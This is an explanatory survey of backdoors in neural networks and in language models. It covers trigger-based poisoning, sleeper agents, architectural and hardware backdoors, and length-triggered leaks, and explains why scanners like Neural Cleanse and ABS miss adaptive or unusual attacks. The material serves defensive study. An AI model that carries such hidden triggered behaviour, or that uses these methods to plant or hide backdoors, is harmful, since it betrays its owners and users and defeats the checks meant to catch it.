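# Backdoor detection and removal in neural networks: threat models, guarantees and false assurance

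## What is a backdoor, and what can a defence against one claim?

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that the network shows only when a certain pattern, phrase or condition, called the trigger, is present in its input. Some researchers call a backdoor a trojan. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large collection of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts those numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules, and it is hard to read from the weights. Anyone who controls the examples, the training run or the finished weights can therefore add a behaviour that the model's eventual owner never asked for.

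The first attacks of this kind appeared in 2017, and the first defences were published a year later. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate these defences, found 181 papers on the subject at nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. The defences do different jobs under different assumptions, so a claim that one of them works means little unless the reader knows what it is meant to do and what it assumes.

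### A stop sign with a sticker on it

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard example, in which a user who cannot afford to train a network unknowingly pays a dishonest trainer to do it. The user fixes the architecture (the number and arrangement of the network's layers), receives the trained weights, and accepts them if the network is accurate enough on a validation set of labelled examples that the trainer never sees.

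For the demonstration, the researchers used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They added photographs of stop signs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to the training data and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

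Their definition has two conditions. Here f is the backdoored network, h is the network that honest training would have produced, and P(x) = 1 when the input x contains the trigger. First, f must reach the user's accuracy threshold on the user's validation set. Second, whenever P(x) = 1, f must give an output of the attacker's choosing that differs from h(x). The definition doesn't restrict P, so the trigger can be a yellow square, a flower or a picture of a bomb, all of which they tried.

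Two measures follow from the two conditions. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fires. For the traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues reported these percentages:

| Network | Clean accuracy, average | Stop | Speed limit | Warning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0 | 89.7 | 88.3 | 91.0 | – |
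| Yellow square | 89.3 | 87.8 | 82.9 | 93.3 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 88.4 | 76.3 | 91.4 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 89.9 | 84.7 | 93.1 | 93.7 |

A user who looked only at average accuracy would have no reason to reject the network with the yellow-square backdoor, and would slightly prefer the one with the flower backdoor to the clean one. Accuracy on speed-limit signs did fall in all three backdoored networks, by 12 points for the bomb. But the user has only a threshold, not a clean network to compare with, and networks that nobody has tampered with are often weak on one class. The drop also doesn't always occur. In the same researchers' experiments with handwritten digits, where the trigger was a single bright pixel, the backdoored networks misclassified clean images about as often as the clean network did (around 0.5%), while at most 0.09% of triggered images failed to activate the backdoor.

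More testing of the same kind would not help, because the validation set contains no triggers. Even if one validation image in a thousand showed a stop sign with a yellow square on it, the backdoor would lower the measured accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, much smaller than the differences in the table.

Language models can carry backdoors too. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small models (trained them further on a narrower set of examples) to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, for example, the model should reply Lima. In one design, starting the question with "Quartz ledger:" makes the model agree with the user instead. Attack success rates were close to 100%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 88%. The trigger is four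 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes). The main model in the study has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so there are nearly 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token phrases, too many to find the trigger by trying them all.

The hidden behaviour may be more elaborate. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA, describes a model that answers the question properly and then, if the trigger phrase was present, moves on to advertising a fictional product. Researchers call a language model a sleeper agent when a backdoor switches it from normal to harmful behaviour.

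### Four different tasks

A defender can intervene at several points. Someone who holds the training data can screen it for examples that an attacker has tampered with. Someone who holds a finished model can try to decide whether it contains a backdoor, which is called model-level detection. Input-level detection checks, while the model runs, whether a particular input activates a backdoor. Removal means changing or wrapping the model so that a backdoor no longer works, whether or not anyone has found it.

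A defence that succeeds at one of these tasks may not help much with the others. Data screening is no use to a buyer who receives only the weights. IARPA's programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data. A reliable run-time filter protects the system it is attached to, but the backdoor remains in the weights, and an attacker can still trigger it in any copy that runs without the filter.

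A defender can also know that a model is bad without knowing its trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in a post on the forum LessWrong, describe training a few hundred backdoored language models and then trying to expose them. They could easily tell that something about the models was odd, but recovering the trigger was hard. A standard method of searching for prompts that produce the bad behaviour found other prompts that worked but never the planted one, and their best method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. An owner who knows only that a model is bad can discard it but cannot filter inputs for the trigger.

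Even finding the trigger does not remove the backdoor. Khilar's method identifies a trigger token from the changes that fine-tuning made to certain weights. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%, so the backdoor's mechanism was either in other weights or duplicated there.

Removal can also go ahead without any detection, at a price. As Reese and colleagues point out, it costs some clean accuracy, which is a pure loss if the model had no backdoor, and it may only make the backdoor fire less often. Their programme scored removal by a quantity called fidelity:

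fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

Here ASR is the attack success rate. A method that cuts ASR from 100% to 20% while clean accuracy falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A method that cuts ASR only to 28% but leaves clean accuracy unchanged gets the same score. The single score is convenient for a leaderboard, but a user needs to see ASR and clean accuracy separately.

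### What is missing from "this defence detects backdoors"

The sentence leaves open which of the tasks the defence performs, among other details. Khilar's method is a good example because the paper supplies most of them. The method's main task is to identify a token of the trigger phrase, given a finished model.

Whether the method detects backdoors depends on the attack. The backdoors were phrases installed by fine-tuning on poisoned examples. Against ordinary versions of these, the method identified a correct token in all 14 cases. Khilar also tried an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the backdoor with it in mind. The method then failed on all eight models, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

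The 14 successes came from two language models of roughly 360 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and Khilar makes no claim about models much above a billion parameters.

The method needs the suspect model's weights, a trusted copy of the model from which the fine-tuning started, and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that model for comparison. It does not need to run the suspect model. A threat model states what the attacker can control and what the defender knows, has and can do, so these requirements describe only the defender's half. Threat models can differ even when papers use the same terms. In *BadNets*, the attacker may do anything to the training, including setting weights by hand, and the defender can only measure accuracy. The defender in Hughes and colleagues' work has the weights and knows what the attacker wants the model to do, but has no training data. Khilar's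 defender does not know what the attacker wants. A result under one of these threat models is not evidence about the others without further argument.

A detector's performance is always described by at least two rates. The detection rate is the share of backdoored models (or triggered inputs) that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean ones that it wrongly flags. Both are needed, because a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, complain that almost all defence papers evaluate only on backdoored models and so report no false positives. Khilar does report them. On the yes-or-no question of whether a backdoor is present, a rescaled version of the statistic flagged none of six clean models. Six is a small sample, though, and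 a detector that wrongly flagged a third of all clean models would still flag none of six about one time in eleven.

Some evaluations, including IARPA's later rounds, instead report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the detector assigns a higher score to a random backdoored model than to a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. A value below 1 does not determine either error rate, because both depend on the threshold the user chooses for flagging a model.

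Proved or measured? Everything in Khilar's results is measured. A guarantee, or certificate, is a proved statement about a defence together with the conditions under which it holds. Pichler and colleagues offer a good model of how to state one. They fix the training algorithm, the size of the training set, the fraction that the attacker may replace, and the number of clean examples that the defender holds. They also fix a set of allowed pairs, each consisting of a distribution of clean data and a distribution of backdoored data. The risk of a detector on one such pair is

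risk = ½ × (probability of flagging a clean model + probability of missing a backdoored one)

and a detector is "α-error" if its risk is at most α for every pair in the set. Flipping a coin gives α = 0.5. A detector with α = 0.05 might still miss up to 10% of backdoored models, provided that it then raised no false alarms at all.

The guarantee must hold "for every pair", so it covers the worst case in the set of attacks, though not attacks outside that set. A measured rate is an average over the models that someone built for testing, and an attacker's model may differ from all of them. The definition does not establish whether any detector satisfies it for an interesting set of attacks.

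A complete claim about Khilar's method is longer than "this defence detects backdoors", but far more useful. It would read roughly as follows: given a suspect model's weights, the trusted model it descends from and five clean related models, the method identified a token of the trigger for all 14 backdoors that ordinary fine-tuning had put into two small language models, but for none of eight models whose attacker had trained against the method.

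### What would a clean model be?

All these error rates presuppose that models come in two kinds, backdoored and clean. The distinction is harder to draw than it looks.

A backdoor is easily confused with an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies it. The journal version of *BadNets* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) separates the two by the history of the model. An adversarial example exploits an honestly trained network, and the attacker has to search for an alteration that works. With a backdoor, the attacker has corrupted the network itself and can choose the trigger freely. A defender has only the model, not its history, and in both cases sees that a patch on the image changes the answer. Reese and colleagues write that false positives were a major problem throughout their programme, partly for this reason and partly because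 detectors picked up plain misclassification errors. Their evaluators tried to keep the categories apart by building test models that were accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, but the confusion persisted.

Honestly trained models can contain something very close to a backdoor. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) defined a backdoor by behaviour alone: the model is accurate, but one fixed transformation sends most inputs of some class to a wrong target class, and a human would still classify the altered inputs correctly. They examined 56 ordinary models downloaded from the internet and found 315 such backdoors, at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.82% of a 50,000-image test set to a single class. In a model that judges whether film reviews are favourable,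 inserting the word "tomatoes" could reverse the verdict on 90% of the test reviews.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from an ordinary feature, so every defence must make some assumption, openly or not. They pasted hats onto some training pictures of cats, kept the correct label "cat", and obtained a classifier that leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared. Every doctored example was a plausible picture with a true label. Ordinary data can produce a similar effect. In ImageNet, a standard image collection that nobody had doctored for the purpose, adding a tennis ball to a picture pushes classifiers towards the answer "tennis ball".

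"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a given feature when exactly k training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is g(k + 1) − g(k), the difference that one more such example makes. If a natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger, the method will flag the natural feature. The paper accepts this, arguing that the natural feature would have made a better trigger.

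Researchers disagree about whether a scanner is wrong to raise an alarm over a natural feature. *EX-RAY* (2021) counts such an alarm as a false positive, while Tao and colleagues count it as a correct detection. The first convention suits someone who wants to know whether a supplier is dishonest, because it counts only what was planted. The second suits someone who fears that a sticker will fool a car's vision system and has little reason to care how the weakness got there. Test collections such as IARPA's label models by whether the evaluators planted something, so false positive rates measured on them follow the first convention.

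Language models pose a further difficulty because they are meant to respond differently to different prompts. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:". The model switches to Spanish, which mechanically looks much like a backdoor. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes models with planted backdoors that switch the output to French or German when a particular sequence of three random words appears. Both examples involve the same kind of change in output, but only the second is a backdoor, because the user did not ask for the switch and does not know about it. Inspecting the weights cannot establish what the user wants or knows.

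Hughes and colleagues infer that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do, which seems too strong. Khilar's method found its 14 triggers without this knowledge, because it could compare the model with a trusted earlier version. But the comparison only shows what has changed, and a legitimate command added in fine-tuning would be a change too, so someone still has to decide which conditional behaviours are acceptable.

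That judgement can be difficult. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes backdoors that activate when the meaning of a prompt satisfies one or more conditions, whatever its wording. To teach the models to distinguish the trigger from similar prompts, the training data included prompts close to it in meaning, paired with ordinary helpful answers. Someone who only glanced at the outputs of one such model could mistake its behaviour for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, which language models often show without anyone having planted it.

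## Who is the attacker, and what does the defender have to work with?

Papers on backdoors often leave it unclear who plants the backdoor and who triggers it, as *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) points out. It separates three parties: a data provider, who contributes some of the training data, a model owner, who trains and deploys the model, and the end users. In its attack, the data provider is dishonest and the model owner is a victim. A user may be an accomplice who enters the trigger deliberately, or another victim who enters it without knowing the backdoor exists. In *BadNets*, the attacker is the party that trains the model for a customer. Screening the training data could therefore protect the model owner in *MetaBackdoor*, but not the customer in *BadNets*, because the trainer can add bad examples after the screening.

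### How a backdoor gets into a model

Poisoning, which means planting a backdoor only by altering training data, gives the attacker the least power. The attacker cannot edit the weights or the training settings. The stop signs relabelled as speed-limit signs are the simplest kind of poisoning, and a person can catch them by comparing labels with pictures. Clean-label poisoning leaves every label correct, as with the hats on cats, so a defender has to look for patterns across many examples instead of checking labels. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) lists a clean-label attack on language models, ProAttack, in which the prompt itself serves as the trigger.

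An attacker who controls the training code can leave the stored data clean and add triggers while the program runs, or have the program optimise for something other than the stated goal. Screening the data is then useless, and reading the code helps only if the defender knows it is the code that ran. Such an attacker can also train the model to look normal to a detector, though this can weaken the backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, the paper behind their forum post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored models to stay close to the original model on ordinary inputs. A backdoor that made answers negative still fired on about 68% of triggered prompts, excluding models that the training wrecked. One that switched off refusals of harmful requests fired on only about 9%, compared with 39% without the added constraint.

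Training usually starts from random weights and shuffles the examples, so an attacker who supplies the random numbers has some influence over the finished model, even if the data and code pass inspection. To rule this out, the defender has to generate the random numbers themselves or repeat the training with fresh ones.

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker supplies the finished model and may have set its weights directly. There may then be no poisoned examples for data screening to find, and no traces of poisoned training for a scanner to detect. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner built at Microsoft that looks for such traces. It relies on language models memorising the examples that taught them the backdoor, and the researchers state that they assume the backdoor came from fine-tuning on such examples.

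Standard malware scanners don't detect backdoored weights, because the weights are only numbers. As Microsoft explains in the announcement of its backdoor scanner, malware scanners look for ordinary malicious code, which a model file can also contain and which runs as soon as someone loads the file. Backdoored weights can still do similar damage. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

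The architecture can carry a backdoor by itself. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys attacks that add a hidden branch to the network, which stays inactive until the trigger appears. It describes an experiment in which Langford and colleagues reset all the weights and retrained on clean images. The architectural backdoor still fired on 96.2% of triggered inputs, while a backdoor of the *BadNets* kind fired on fewer than 2%. Cleaning the data, examining the weights and retraining from scratch therefore don't address this kind of backdoor, and the defender has to inspect the architecture. In a study by Langford's group, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted branch.

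Nobody knows how common architectural backdoors are. The company Protect AI scanned the public model hub Hugging Face and flagged about 51,700 models as unsafe or suspicious for various reasons. Some of these models have branches that look like backdoors, but according to Childress and colleagues, no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger those branches.

The last channel is the software and hardware that runs the model. A compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for a particular chip, can add a hidden branch after the model has been trained and inspected. The ImpNet paper describes an attack of this kind that leaves clean accuracy unchanged and that a defender can expose only by taking apart the compiled code. Chips can contain malicious logic too. If the whole backdoor is in the compiler or the chip, the model file is clean, so examining it cannot reveal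 the backdoor.

### A few hundred documents

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, uses a huge body of text, mostly scraped from the web. Anyone can put a page on the web, so the threat depends on how many pages an attacker needs. Researchers used to assume that the attacker controlled a percentage of the text, such as 0.1%.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard recipe for efficient training, so larger models got proportionally more text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. To make the models write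 gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text in which gibberish followed the phrase.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50. The trigger raised it by over 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

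Expressing the poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage is misleading, because training sets grow with models while the number of documents the attacker must plant stays about the same. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% of the text is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length used in the experiment. A fixed percentage would imply that larger models are harder to poison, when a larger corpus actually offers more places to plant the documents.

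Claims about defences have the same problem. Suppose a defence tolerates poison in up to 0.001% of the training tokens. That is about 71 documents for the smallest of these models, too few to cover the attack, and about 1,500 for the largest, which is enough. Success at high poisoning rates also does not carry over to low ones, since a filter that finds poison when it makes up 1% of the data may well miss it at one token in 600,000. A threat model should therefore give both the number of poisoned examples and the size of the training set.

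The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the attack success rate still depended largely on the number of poisoned ones. But gibberish is easy to teach, and a different backdoor, which switched the output from English to German, slowly weakened when they continued pretraining on clean text. They also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

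In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer's command line. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command in about 92% of triggered cases, and the attack still sometimes succeeded at 0.0005%. The success rate rose with model size. So a backdoor can survive clean post-training even when its behaviour is more dangerous than producing gibberish. Zhang's percentages don't establish whether such a backdoor also needs only a constant number of poisoned documents.

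### What the defender holds

A defender who has the training data can screen it for suspicious examples and retrain without them. Hughes and colleagues think a defender shouldn't count on having it. Training data is fairly easy to check, so an attacker who took even a little care would have deleted the examples that planted the backdoor after training, and an outside auditor may never have had the data.

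A few clean samples are much easier to get. With them, the defender can measure clean accuracy and fine-tune the model to try to weaken the backdoor. In one test, Wen and colleagues took a model with a backdoor that made it reveal its hidden instructions and fine-tuned it on an unrelated task, sorting news stories. The attack success rate fell to about 40%, so the backdoor was weakened but not removed. The model's accuracy on the news stories was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model that had started out clean, so a defender could not have detected the remaining backdoor from accuracy on the new task.

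A defender with white-box access can see the model's weights, and can use them to watch the network's internal activity or calculate which changes to an input would push the output in a given direction. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files, so it cannot check a model that customers can only query through an API. A defender with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, and will miss a backdoor unless one of those inputs comes close to the trigger.

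Khilar's method needs a reference model, which is a trusted model related to the suspect one, usually the version from which fine-tuning started. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) also looks for backdoors by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. This comparison is powerful because the defender can ignore everything that stayed the same, but it therefore can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the reference model. Zhang's backdoors entered during pretraining, so both the pretrained model and the agent would contain them. Hughes and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that the defender has a trusted reference model.

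The table sets these kinds of access against the attacker's channels, with a typical situation for each combination.

| What the attacker controls | Defender has training data and weights | Defender has weights only | Defender can only send queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A laboratory pretrains a model on scraped web pages | A company downloads an open model that an honest developer trained on scraped web pages | A customer uses that developer's model through an API |
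| Training code, randomness or weights | A hospital sends its data to a contractor and gets back a trained model | A user downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger's page on a public hub | A customer uses an API whose operator, or an insider there, planted the backdoor |
| Architecture | A team trains on its own data, using a network design copied from a public repository | A user downloads a complete model, wiring included, from a public hub | A customer queries a hosted model built on a tampered design |
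| Compiler or chip | A laboratory runs its own model through another firm's compiler | A firm holds a clean model file and runs it on bought-in chips | A buyer gets a sealed device with the model inside |

A defence that is useful in one cell can be worthless in another. The hospital still has the data it sent out, but even a thorough search of it would find nothing, because the contractor added the poison later. A search is more likely to help the laboratory with the scraped pages, because the poison must be somewhere in the data it holds.

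### Must the defender know what the attacker wants?

Detection would be trivial if defenders knew the trigger, but they rarely do. Researchers disagree about whether defenders can be expected to know the harmful behaviour. Hughes and colleagues think defence is impossible without that knowledge, partly because some innocent instructions look like backdoors. They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for cannot find it. The defenders they have in mind start with a list of worries, like an employee who audits a laboratory's model for attempts to escape human control, or an outside auditor who checks whether a model is secretly loyal to some individual.

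Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft take the opposite position, writing that meaningful detection must work while "making no assumptions about the trigger or backdoor behavior". They want to scan public repositories, where nobody can list what every uploader might have wanted. They object to earlier methods that require knowledge of the attacker's task or a set of prompts that activate the backdoor, which they call unrealistic. One of the test models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* illustrates their worry. When its trigger is present, it answers the question as usual but works in a fact or comparison about whales, which no auditor would list as a harmful behaviour.

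The two teams are partly addressing different tasks, but they also disagree on a factual question: whether a backdoor leaves traces that don't depend on its purpose. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it does, and point to memorised training examples and to unusual internal activity when the trigger is present. Hughes and colleagues reply that the scanner's threat model assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt. Microsoft itself reports that the method works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the reliance on memorised examples with a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The test used a simplified version of the scanner's first step, but it suggests the traces are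 much fainter when the trigger is a topic.

Knowing the attacker's aim doesn't guarantee success either. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed they knew the harmful action and tried to find the circumstances that trigger it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. One backdoor in *ToxScreen* makes a model hostile towards a particular public figure whenever that person comes up. A defender who knows only that the attacker wants the model to be hostile towards someone still has to guess who that person is.

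For input-level detection, the defender may need less. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which simple classifiers used a sleeper agent's internal activity to predict when it was about to misbehave. The area under the ROC curve was above 0.99, even when the examples used to build the classifiers were generic and did not contain the trigger. According to the same paper, a backdoor trained against a known classifier, or a different family of models, may not show the same signal.

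Both positions are overstated. Detection without knowledge of the attacker's goal is possible, since Microsoft's scanner does it in the cases it was built for. But the scanner relies instead on assumptions about the trigger and the training, and an attacker can violate those too.

### Triggers outside the text, backdoors outside the file

Bullwinkel and colleagues define a sleeper agent as a model that changes its behaviour when its input x contains a trigger T. In *MetaBackdoor*, the trigger is the length of the input rather than any part of its content, so the words can be entirely ordinary. Language models have to track the position of each token to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and this gives the network information about length. With only 90 poisoned examples, the average attack success rate was 91%.

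Long inputs occur naturally, so a victim can set off this backdoor just by continuing to talk. Wen and colleagues simulated conversations with a model whose backdoor tries to email the conversation to an attacker. The model produced a correct leak in 1% of trials below 500 tokens and in 75% of the 32 trials at 700 tokens or more. They call this a proof of concept because real damage would depend on whether the surrounding software sends the email.

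They then tried three existing defences, including ONION and BAIT. ONION deletes words that look out of place, but these inputs contain none. Even at ONION's most aggressive setting, the attack success rate was 90.5%, and the small drop came from the deletions making some inputs too short. BAIT, a black-box scanner that searches for suspicious outputs, flagged none of the backdoored models.

STRIP mixes other text into an input and checks whether the model's answers stay suspiciously uniform, which it measures as low entropy. The mixing added about 60 tokens, and the backdoor fired once an input reached 90 tokens, so STRIP caught it only when the added text happened to push the input past that threshold. For inputs of 65 to 70 tokens, entropy was 0.01 in the backdoored model and 0.79 in the clean one. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the figures were 1.04 and 0.98, too close to tell the models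 apart.

Wen and colleagues don't conclude that such backdoors are undetectable. A tester can vary the length while keeping the meaning fixed, and watch for a sudden change in behaviour. The difficulty is in thinking to test length at all, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks with other unusual triggers, such as fine-tuning the model or a set of short strings scattered through a conversation.

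Bullwinkel and colleagues also study what a defender can learn from the model files alone, which assumes that the files contain the backdoor. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) shows that a supplier of both the model and the chip can split a backdoor between the two. The model file then behaves normally on trusted hardware, and a defender who scans it examines only part of the backdoor.

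## How do scanners judge an image classifier, and when do they misjudge it?

Most scanners for image classifiers are built for a defender who has the model's weights and perhaps a few clean pictures, but not the training data. An image classifier is much easier to search for a backdoor because it gives each picture one label from a fixed list of classes. The attacker usually wants to push pictures into one of these classes, so a scanner can try each in turn. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced an influential scanner based on this idea, and many later detectors have the same structure.

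### The smallest patch that changes every answer

If a backdoor makes a classifier call any picture with a yellow square a speed-limit sign, changing only the pixels under the square is enough to produce that label. For a class without a backdoor, a single alteration that works on every picture probably has to cover much more of the image. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest such alteration for each class, then checks whether one is far smaller than the others.

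An alteration consists of a pattern Δ, which supplies a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. The mask determines how much of the original picture x the pattern replaces:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For a candidate class t, the scanner searches for the m and Δ that minimise

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|, over a set of clean pictures x

Here f is the classifier, and the loss is high when f gives an answer other than t. The size |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The weight λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large mask, and the scanner adjusts λ so that more than 99% of the clean pictures end up in class t. Searching for a pattern that acts like a trigger is called trigger inversion.

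After repeating the search for every class, the scanner has one mask size per class and computes an anomaly index for each:

index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the classes' mask sizes from the median size. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The scanner flags any class whose mask is smaller than the median and whose index exceeds 2.

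Suppose a classifier has ten classes, with mask sizes of 25, 90, 92, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 108 and 110. The median is 99 and the MAD is 6.5, so the denominator of the anomaly index is about 9.6. The smallest mask is 74 below the median, which gives it an index of about 7.7, so the scanner flags that mask's class.

If the backdoored class's mask size were 97 instead of 25, as might happen with a large trigger or one spread thinly over the whole picture, the median would still be 99, the MAD would be 5, and the class would have an index of about 0.3. The smallest mask, 90, would then belong to a clean class and have an index of only 1.2. The model would pass, although its backdoor may work just as well as before.

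In Wang and colleagues' own tests, six backdoored models all had an index above 3, and their six clean counterparts were below 2. The search did not always find the attacker's pattern. In one face-recognition model, the planted square had a mask size of 3,481, but the search found a trigger of size 311 in a different part of the picture. A smaller mask stands out more, which makes detection easier, but the defender may learn little about what the real trigger looks like.

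### One small trigger, every input, one class

If a trigger sends every input to class t, Neural Cleanse will find a mask for t no larger than the trigger, provided its search finds the minimum. It also assumes that clean classes need much larger masks. It therefore relies on the attacker using one small trigger that works on every input and targets one class, or at most a few.

Wang and colleagues tested what happens when these conditions fail. On GTSRB, a German traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes and 32-by-32-pixel pictures, a white square escaped detection once it was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the picture. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, they could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the picture, because the clean classes needed larger masks too. When they planted separate backdoors for more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes, small masks were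 no longer unusual and the outlier test failed. The search still recovered a correct trigger for every infected class, so a person who inspected the patterns might have noticed the backdoors that the test missed.

The search can also miss a trigger that works only on pictures of one class, because it looks for an alteration that works on all of them. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) search each pair of source and target classes separately. For 43 classes, this means 1,806 searches instead of 43. Their method also accounts for pairs that the classifier tends to confuse anyway, which need little alteration even without a backdoor.

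Neural Cleanse can fail even when an attack meets all its assumptions. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, proved that it can never flag a model with only two classes. With two mask sizes, the median lies halfway between them, so both are the same distance from it. The MAD equals that distance, so the index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, which is too low to flag the model.

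They also tried four large networks on GTSRB and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The trigger was a simple white shape covering 3.5% of the picture, and the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time in every case. For each of the eight combinations of network and dataset, they scanned one clean and one backdoored model. Neural Cleanse judged both models correctly for only one combination. It flagged both in two others and judged both clean in the remaining five. In the deeper networks, the patterns it found looked more like typical features of the target class than like the trigger. One pair of models per combination is too few to estimate error rates, but the scanner was designed to catch this kind of backdoor.

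### Compromised neurons and example models

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), also from 2019, looks for the backdoor in the network's internal units, called neurons. It varies one neuron's activation (the number it passes on) while holding the other neurons in the same layer fixed. If some range of activations strongly raises the score of one class, ABS marks the neuron as suspicious. It then inverts a trigger for each of the ten most suspicious neurons and flags the model if any of these triggers works on more than 88% of clean pictures. ABS assumes that one neuron, or a small group, carries the backdoor.

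Whether ABS detects a backdoor depends on how the attacker trained the model. Qiu and colleagues got ABS to work only when they poisoned half of the training pictures. With 11% poisoned, the backdoors still fired on over 99% of triggered pictures, but ABS did not flag the models and gave them almost the same scores as clean ones. They suggest that lighter poisoning spreads the backdoor over many neurons. In another test, they kept the backdoored model's weights close to those of a clean model, and the clean model scored higher than the backdoored one in two of four comparisons. They count this as an ordinary failure within ABS's threat model, though it is close to an adaptive attack.

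Their verdict on ABS is harsher than some later results suggest. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, report that ABS detected 98.9% of CIFAR-10 models with a patch trigger, at a false positive rate of about 4%, but only 19.7% of models trained on handwritten digits. However, they set the ABS threshold using backdoored models of the same kind as those they tested, which a defender facing an unknown attack could not do.

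MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection) classifies a model by its outputs, without trying to find a trigger. The defender trains thousands of small example models, some clean and some with backdoors of many kinds, and records their outputs on a set of test inputs. A meta-classifier learns from these outputs to tell the two groups apart, then scores the suspect model. This works only if the suspect resembles the example models in everything except the backdoor.

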